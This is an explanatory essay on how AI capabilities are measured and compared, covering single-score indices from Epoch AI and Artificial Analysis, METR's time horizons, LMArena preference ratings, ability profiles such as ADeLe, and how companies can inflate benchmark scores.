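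According to Epoch AI, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equivalence depends on the choice of the S-shaped curve. A different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the sizes of the gaps between them.

### How much one number misses

Ho and colleagues assumed that one number can capture a model's capabilities, although they write that this is "of course not the case". They wanted to see how far the simplest version would get.

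The predictions were fairly accurate. They accounted for 71% of the differences between models on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on benchmarks with more than 40. According to Epoch AI, the index also has a median rank correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it, although its correlation with one of them is only 0.46.

A better test is whether the index predicts something that isn't part of it. Ho and colleagues compared it with the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest, where the index accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon (R² = 0.85). The median R² for individual benchmarks was 0.62. For GPT-5, the formula gives a horizon of about three hours, while the measured horizon is 2 hours and 17 minutes.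 This is a good result, but release dates probably inflate it, since newer models have both higher capabilities and longer horizons.

The remaining errors, called residuals, show what the single number leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that the companies focused on different skills. The pattern fits the "Claudiness" component that Epoch AI found, though the two studies used much the same data.

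Newer models are uneven too. GPT-6 Astra, which trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, scored 170 on mathematics, according to Lee. This means it did as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with an overall score of 170. Its mathematics score was six points above its software engineering score, a meaningful gap, since five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon when Epoch AI launched the index.

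The result also depends on how researchers group questions into benchmarks. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered them separately, its questions would count about twice as much, even though the models' answers hadn't changed. The result doesn't account for a model's price or speed.

An index also inherits the faults of its benchmarks. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% came with any evidence of construct validity. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had reviewed eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three flawed, and had too little information about the other four.

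### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The company Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand instead of estimating difficulties. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the version from November 2026 is a weighted average of nine benchmarks in four categories:

| Category | Tasks and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | Long business projects (15%), workflows across several apps (5%), questions about long documents (5%) |
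| Coding (25%) | Changes to existing software (15%), tasks on a computer's command line (10%) |
| Science (25%) | Scientific tasks on the command line (15%), physics research problems (10%) |
| General (25%) | Factual knowledge (10%), not making up answers (5%), very hard questions from many fields (10%) |

Readers can easily see what counts in Artificial Analysis' main index and how much, which is an advantage over Epoch AI's method. But someone still has to decide that avoiding made-up answers deserves 5% of the score rather than 20%, and a hospital might well disagree. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indexes for fields such as law and medicine, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in the work. The main index uses mostly text and only English.

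The weights have also changed. Tasks in which models act as agents counted for 34% of the score in June 2026, while the corresponding category counts for 25% as of November. Suppose model X scores 70 on those tasks and 50 on everything else, while model Y scores 50 on those tasks and 58 on everything else. X would lead by 56.8 to 55.3 under the June weights, but Y would lead by 56 to 55 under the November weights.

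Artificial Analysis published nine versions of the index in 2026. In January, the company dropped three benchmarks that, according to VentureBeat, AI companies had long cited in their marketing. In June, it removed another because the benchmark no longer separated the leading models (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Of the benchmarks in the June version, only the test of factual knowledge remained in November without a major change. The company had removed or replaced the others, in some cases with harder versions.

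These revisions keep the index useful for choosing between current models but make it a poor record of progress. In August, Artificial Analysis gave the leading model, Claude Opus 5, a score of 63. Later in the year, Improvado, a marketing software company, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied on the index at 53. The newer models were almost certainly no less capable, so Artificial Analysis had probably switched to harder tests.

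### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more familiar unit, time. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long they take, then has AI models try the same tasks. For each model, it draws a curve showing how the chance of success falls for tasks that take people longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human task time at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI model spends on it.

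Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time-horizon measure. They estimated that the best models had horizons of about 50 minutes and that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year.

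Hours have a true zero, so a 20-hour horizon is twice as long as a 10-hour one, but the model isn't necessarily twice as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

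METR's trend is more certain than its individual time horizons. METR (2026) warned in March, when it had about 230 tasks, that a horizon could often be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

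The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. Most of the tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude; two orders of magnitude below 27 hours is about 16 minutes. Models seem to lag on work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

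*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the horizons that Naam inferred from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This comparison relies on a conversion from one index to the other, so it doesn't test METR's measurements directly. But OpenAI also reported that in October its agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours on this work, not 27 hours. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, while a company's real tasks often depend on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge.

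### Preference ratings

LMArena doesn't need correct answers at all. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Ratings like these usually follow the system that chess players use:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

If A's rating is 100 points higher than B's, A should win 64% of the votes. With a 200-point lead, A should win 76%. Votes can cover qualities that are hard to grade automatically, such as whether an explanation is clear, but voters may also reward confident answers that they can't check.

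The formula assumes that preferences are consistent. If model A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A must lead C by 200. Real votes can violate this. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, perhaps because each is good at a different kind of question. If each pair meets equally often, all three models get the same rating and the formula predicts a 50% chance in every contest, which hides the preference voters showed in each pairing.

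Artificial Analysis uses similar ratings for the business projects in its index, with AI models doing some of the judging. It subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000 before applying the 15% weight, so a lead of 400 points adds 3 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 instead could make the same lead add 6 points, even with the weight still at 15%.

Building an index involves many choices, so rankings can differ. According to Improvado, Fable 5.1 and Astra tied on the Artificial Analysis index, Fable 5.1 led narrowly on LMArena's ranking of agents, within the margin of error, and Astra led on Epoch AI's index. The models are so close that small differences in method can change which one ranks first.

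### How companies can game a score

AI companies have good reason to raise a number that customers and investors read. One way is to train models on tasks like those in the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier set of METR's tasks included only 14 in the range of lengths that mattered most for the best models at the time, and most of those were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning tasks. A company could collect or buy similar exercises to train on, and solving even one or two more of the 14 would noticeably lengthen its model's measured time horizon.

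The article doesn't accuse companies of doing this to improve their place on the chart. They may have other reasons to want models that are good at programming and security, and then the gain is real. The score misleads readers who take it as evidence about other kinds of work. This is also why Hong and colleagues compared such training to teaching a student to the SAT.

Companies can also choose which results to show. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions of its models on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. New votes would gradually correct it, but only after the launch announcement. Meta also advertised Llama 4 Maverick using the LMArena rank of a different version from the one it released to the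 public. The advertised version had ranked second, and the released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Indices that rely on companies' own reports have a similar weakness. Epoch AI tries to limit it by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

Contamination means a model saw the test questions or answers during training, possibly by accident. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, wrote new problems to match a popular arithmetic benchmark and gave both sets to the same models. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions tended to drop further. The leading models showed little sign of the problem.

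These models are now old, and test-makers have become more careful. METR, for example, keeps about 85% of its tasks private. But Epoch AI still sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, optimise for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, its index makes open-weight models look closer to the leading ones than they are.

### Do benchmarks repeat the mistakes of IQ tests?

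Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that AI benchmarks resemble IQ tests in a way their designers tend to overlook. Both set a standard for good performance, and choosing that standard requires value judgements. Like "cruel" or "generous", the word "intelligent" both describes and evaluates. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li therefore think a value-neutral benchmark is impossible, and that designers should write down the values behind their choices.

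This argument is convincing, and recent benchmarks illustrate it. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks that covers chip design, finance and quantitative trading but deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Kan and colleagues want to track the areas where they expect the best models to matter most. Someone who cared more about public services would have chosen different tasks, and no experiment could show which choice was right. But this value judgement doesn't make the results subjective, because once the tasks and grading rules are fixed, the number of tasks a model completes is a matter of fact.

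Gebru and Torres (2024) go much further in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad abilities at or above human level, grew out of several overlapping movements, including transhumanism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argue that they still share some of its ideas, such as ranking people by intelligence and wanting to create a superior kind of being. They also object that nobody can properly test the safety of a system that is supposed to do everything.

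Some of the historical connections are real. When Microsoft researchers argued in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI, they took their definition of intelligence from Gottfredson's 1994 statement. But an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true or how people will use it. For example, Galton developed correlation, which Wissler used to challenge Galton's belief about sharp senses. Many people want general AI for reasons unrelated to improving human heredity, such as making money or curing diseases. The objection about safety testing is stronger and doesn't depend on the history.

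Ranking models also differs in important ways from ranking people. Goddard's scores helped officials detain the people who had taken the test. When a model gets a low score, usually fewer customers buy it and its developers try to improve it. Nobody has to believe the score reflects something fixed or hereditary, and a ranking of models doesn't imply a ranking of nationalities or races.

Decisions that a score seems to justify can still harm people. An employer might replace staff because a model tops an index, even though Hong found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index didn't meet the standard for an employee. A clinic might choose a model by its score on an English-language index and then use it with patients who speak Swahili. The staff and patients may not know that the index exists. Documenting the choices behind a benchmark, as Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li recommend, would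 give them or their representatives something specific to object to. For example, Kan and colleagues state which industries their ranking leaves out, so a city council can tell that the ranking wasn't designed for the council's work.

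## Ability profiles as an alternative to one score

OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours is an average over very different kinds of work. The report it comes from, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle "The jagged frontier" because the agents are much better at some tasks than at others. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they succeeded without human help about 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. (These two estimates cover August to mid-October and tasks of any length, so the 46% isn't their average.)

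An average hides this unevenness and also depends on the mix of tasks. If a team gives its agents only these two kinds of work, the same agents will complete about 74% of all tasks when 90% are monitoring, and about 30% when 10% are. Changes in the mix can also distort trends. The 46% was double the figure for March, but OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from better agents.

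An ability profile avoids the problem of combining abilities into one number by scoring each ability separately. But someone has to decide which abilities to list and find a way to measure each one apart from the others.

### How ADeLe builds a profile

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe, a method that measures the demands of a question and the abilities of a model on the same scales.

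One method of building ability profiles starts with 18 rubrics, which are written guides for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities, such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Ratings run from 0 to "5 or more". In one well-known puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

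GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample, and the agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o's ratings averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The next step is to give a model the questions and see how its success rate falls as the demand rises. To measure knowledge of natural science, for example, Zhou and colleagues use only questions on which no other demand is higher than the demand for science. They draw an S-shaped curve through the success rates and define the model's ability as the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, scored 4.3. METR calculates its time horizon the same way, but uses the time humans take to complete a task in place of demand.

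Llama's ability would stay at 4.3 even if the test became harder. It answered 62% of the science questions correctly. Repeating the 699 hardest questions 500 times would lower that figure to below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each difficulty level would not change, so the curve would stay the same.

We can predict whether a model will succeed at a new task by comparing its abilities with the task's demands. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the task demands two levels more than the model has on the second scale. If we compared only the averages, we would expect it to succeed, since the model averages 2.25 and the task 1.25.

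### How well ADeLe predicts success

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 15 models, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, all now old. For each model, they trained a simple program to predict which questions the model would get right, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They compared this program with two others that worked from the text of the question. One used a numerical summary of the words, and the other was a small language model trained for the task.

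A program's score is how often it gives a higher chance of a correct answer to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The figures below are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Summary of the words | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training questions | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
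| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On entirely new benchmarks, the score of the program using demand ratings fell to 0.75, and the other two programs did much worse. Its probability estimates were also more accurate, off by about 2 percentage points on new tasks, compared with 7 or 8 for the trained language model. Training the language model took 300 hours for each model, compared with four seconds for the program using the ratings.

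Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B will do on new tasks. In the 2025 paper, 0.88 is GPT-4o's figure for familiar tasks. It means that, given one task GPT-4o got right and one it got wrong, the program rated the first as more likely to succeed 88% of the time, not that 88% of its predictions were right.

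These are good results, but they are better evidence for describing questions in detail than for splitting ability into 18 parts. The program learned from the demand ratings and didn't use the ability profiles. Zhou and colleagues point out that a model's average accuracy scores only 0.5 on this test, because it assigns every question the same chance of a correct answer. But a single difficulty rating for each question would also beat 0.5. Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the ratings predicted nearly as well as the full set, so a useful profile could probably be much shorter.

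The profiles revealed some differences that a total score would have hidden. Larger models knew more, and models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and, unexpectedly, at questions about what other people think. The last finding is tentative because only about 300 questions tested that ability. Rating the questions also exposed weaknesses in the benchmarks. For example, a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also required high levels of several other abilities.

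Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, which would make an ability of 4 twice an ability of 2. Michell would ask how they know. Agreement between raters shows that people can apply the rubrics consistently, but it isn't evidence that the steps between levels are equal.

### Ten abilities, added up again

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed defining AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They tested for ten abilities drawn from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed. Each is worth up to 10 points, and the total is a percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

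The profile behind GPT-5's 57% is more informative than the total. GPT-5 got the full 10 points each for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. Its total would fall to 44% if memory storage counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

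A system can score 100% only by reaching the adult standard on every ability, whatever the weights. So the total can define the goal, provided we accept the list of abilities. It is less useful for measuring how far a system is from that goal, because the last 10 points might be the hardest to gain, and two systems that both score 60% may have little in common.

Google DeepMind's framework, published in 2026, also has ten parts: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Google DeepMind proposes giving people the same tasks as the model and placing the model's result for each ability within the range of human results. This keeps a separate result for each ability and shows where a model falls short of most people. But the list used by Hendrycks and colleagues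 gives mathematics and speed their own scores and has no separate score for social cognition. A model with poor social skills could therefore look complete on that list but deficient on Google DeepMind's.

### Four axes for the Epoch index

Researchers can also infer the abilities from the scores. A 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index did this after an attempt to put people on the same scale as AI models ran into trouble. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and barely better than chance on very hard science questions, while many models do the opposite. In the original index, higher capability raises the predicted score on every benchmark, so the index can't predict that people will beat a model at puzzles but lose to it at science.

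The extended version gives each person or model four abilities, and each benchmark has a loading for each ability:

predicted score = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × σ(sum of loading × ability − difficulty)

As in the original, σ is an S-shaped curve. A benchmark of visual puzzles might have a large loading for one ability and almost none for the others, so people can outscore models on it even if they trail on other benchmarks. The researchers named the four abilities after the benchmarks that depended on them most purely: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and "legacy QA" (older question-and-answer tests). By the summer of 2026, the leading models were ahead of every group of human experts on scientific knowledge and reasoning but still behind experts on fluid intelligence.

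The four-axis version predicted held-back scores much better than a single axis, but the data could barely support it. Only 6% of test-taker and benchmark pairs had a score, or about six scores per test-taker. Repeated runs of the calculation produced different axes. To get one set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models is probably better than the last. Even then, four out of ten runs put the best models below the average person on fluid intelligence, and six put them above.

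The fourth axis also seems to reflect a time period more than an ability, because the benchmarks that define it are old and nobody had run them on the newest models.

### Do the labels describe real abilities?

The labels in an ability profile need evidence, just as a total score does. Someone who reads that a model has good working memory will expect it to do well on other tasks that need working memory. If it doesn't, the label is misleading, and the reader might have been better off with the total.

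Zhou's team argues in the *ADELE technical blog* for choosing a moderate number of basic abilities in advance instead of deriving them by factor analysis. One reason is that the factors change whenever researchers add new models. For example, Burnell and colleagues found three factors, and soon afterwards Ilić and Gignac found one dominant factor. A fixed list makes profiles comparable from year to year, though the list itself could still be wrong.

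*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested labels from human psychology. The researchers gave 54 open-weight models, from 23 families such as Llama and Qwen, text versions of 13 psychological tasks. The tasks belonged to five groups: working memory, cognitive control, episodic memory (remembering particular events or lists), social reasoning and metacognition.

If the groups are real, a model's results on two working-memory tasks should help predict its result on a third better than its general level alone does. Hou and colleagues left out one family of models at a time and predicted each of its scores from the general factor of the other 12 tasks. They then added the average of the other tasks in the same group as a predictor. The typical error fell by 3%, but the 95% interval runs from a 6% increase to a 6% reduction, so the groups may not have helped.

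They also compared the five groups with random ones. There are 600,600 ways to divide 13 tasks into groups of these sizes, and about one in seven did at least as well as the psychologists' version. In simulated data with groups about as distinct as people's seem to be, hardly any random divisions did as well as the real groups, so the comparison probably would have detected groups that distinct.

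Two of the working-memory tasks, repeating digits and the n-back letter task, show what went wrong. Scores on the two correlated at 0.32 among 345 people but only 0.08 among the models. The text versions left the earlier digits and letters in view, so they may not have tested memory. Hou and colleagues therefore don't conclude that models lack a working memory. They also tested no closed models, so the leading systems might show a different pattern.

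One of the metacognition tasks had a more basic flaw. After each answer, the model bet one or two sweets on being right, which should show how confident it was. Of the 54 models, 37 made the same bet every time, including one that answered 87% of the questions correctly. When Hou and colleagues relabelled the bets A and B and then swapped the labels, most models kept choosing the same letter. A profile would have recorded this as poor metacognition, although the task was mostly measuring a preference for a letter.

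These results are weaker evidence against ADeLe than against the five groups, because ADeLe's ratings predicted success on new tasks and the five groups didn't clearly do so. But that success doesn't confirm each of ADeLe's 18 labels. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* reports that the same models whose benchmark scores fit one general factor still struggle with tasks that people find trivial, which is another reason not to go back to a total score.

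### When to use one number and when to use a profile

One number is usually enough to follow the overall pace of AI progress. Most abilities have improved together, and errors about particular skills matter less over several years. It can also be enough for a first guess about an unfamiliar benchmark, since Zhu's simple average predicted hidden scores almost as well as three factors did. But the number can keep rising while one ability hardly improves, so people who depend on that ability can't rely on the index to track it.

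A company deciding what to delegate needs more detail. OpenAI's two success rates would be more useful to a research manager than any general score, and they don't require a theory of cognitive abilities. If a company has enough examples of its own work, I expect testing models on them to be more reliable than reading a profile. A profile is more useful when the work is new or too varied to test. The company could rate the tasks with ADeLe's rubrics, send each one to a model with the necessary abilities, and keep for its staff the tasks that every model would probably fail. Most of the expense comes from running each model on thousands of rated questions, although Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same profiles from a smaller set.

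A single score can hide a specific danger because weaknesses offset strengths. A model with expert knowledge of toxic chemicals but poor spatial reasoning might have an unremarkable average. A profile would reveal the knowledge, but it could still make the model seem safer than it is. Suppose making a weapon requires level 5 in chemistry and level 4 in planning, and a model is at levels 5 and 2. It would probably fail alone, but it could help someone who plans well and knows little chemistry. Evaluators therefore also need to test what people can do with the model's help.

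Longer profiles also produce more false alarms. Suppose two models are equally good at everything, and an evaluator compares them on 18 abilities with a 5% chance of finding a false difference on each. If the errors are independent, the evaluator has a 60% chance of finding at least one false difference. A company could advertise that difference as a strength, just as it can choose the benchmark that makes its model look best. Evaluators can make this harder by naming the abilities that matter for a decision before they see any scores.
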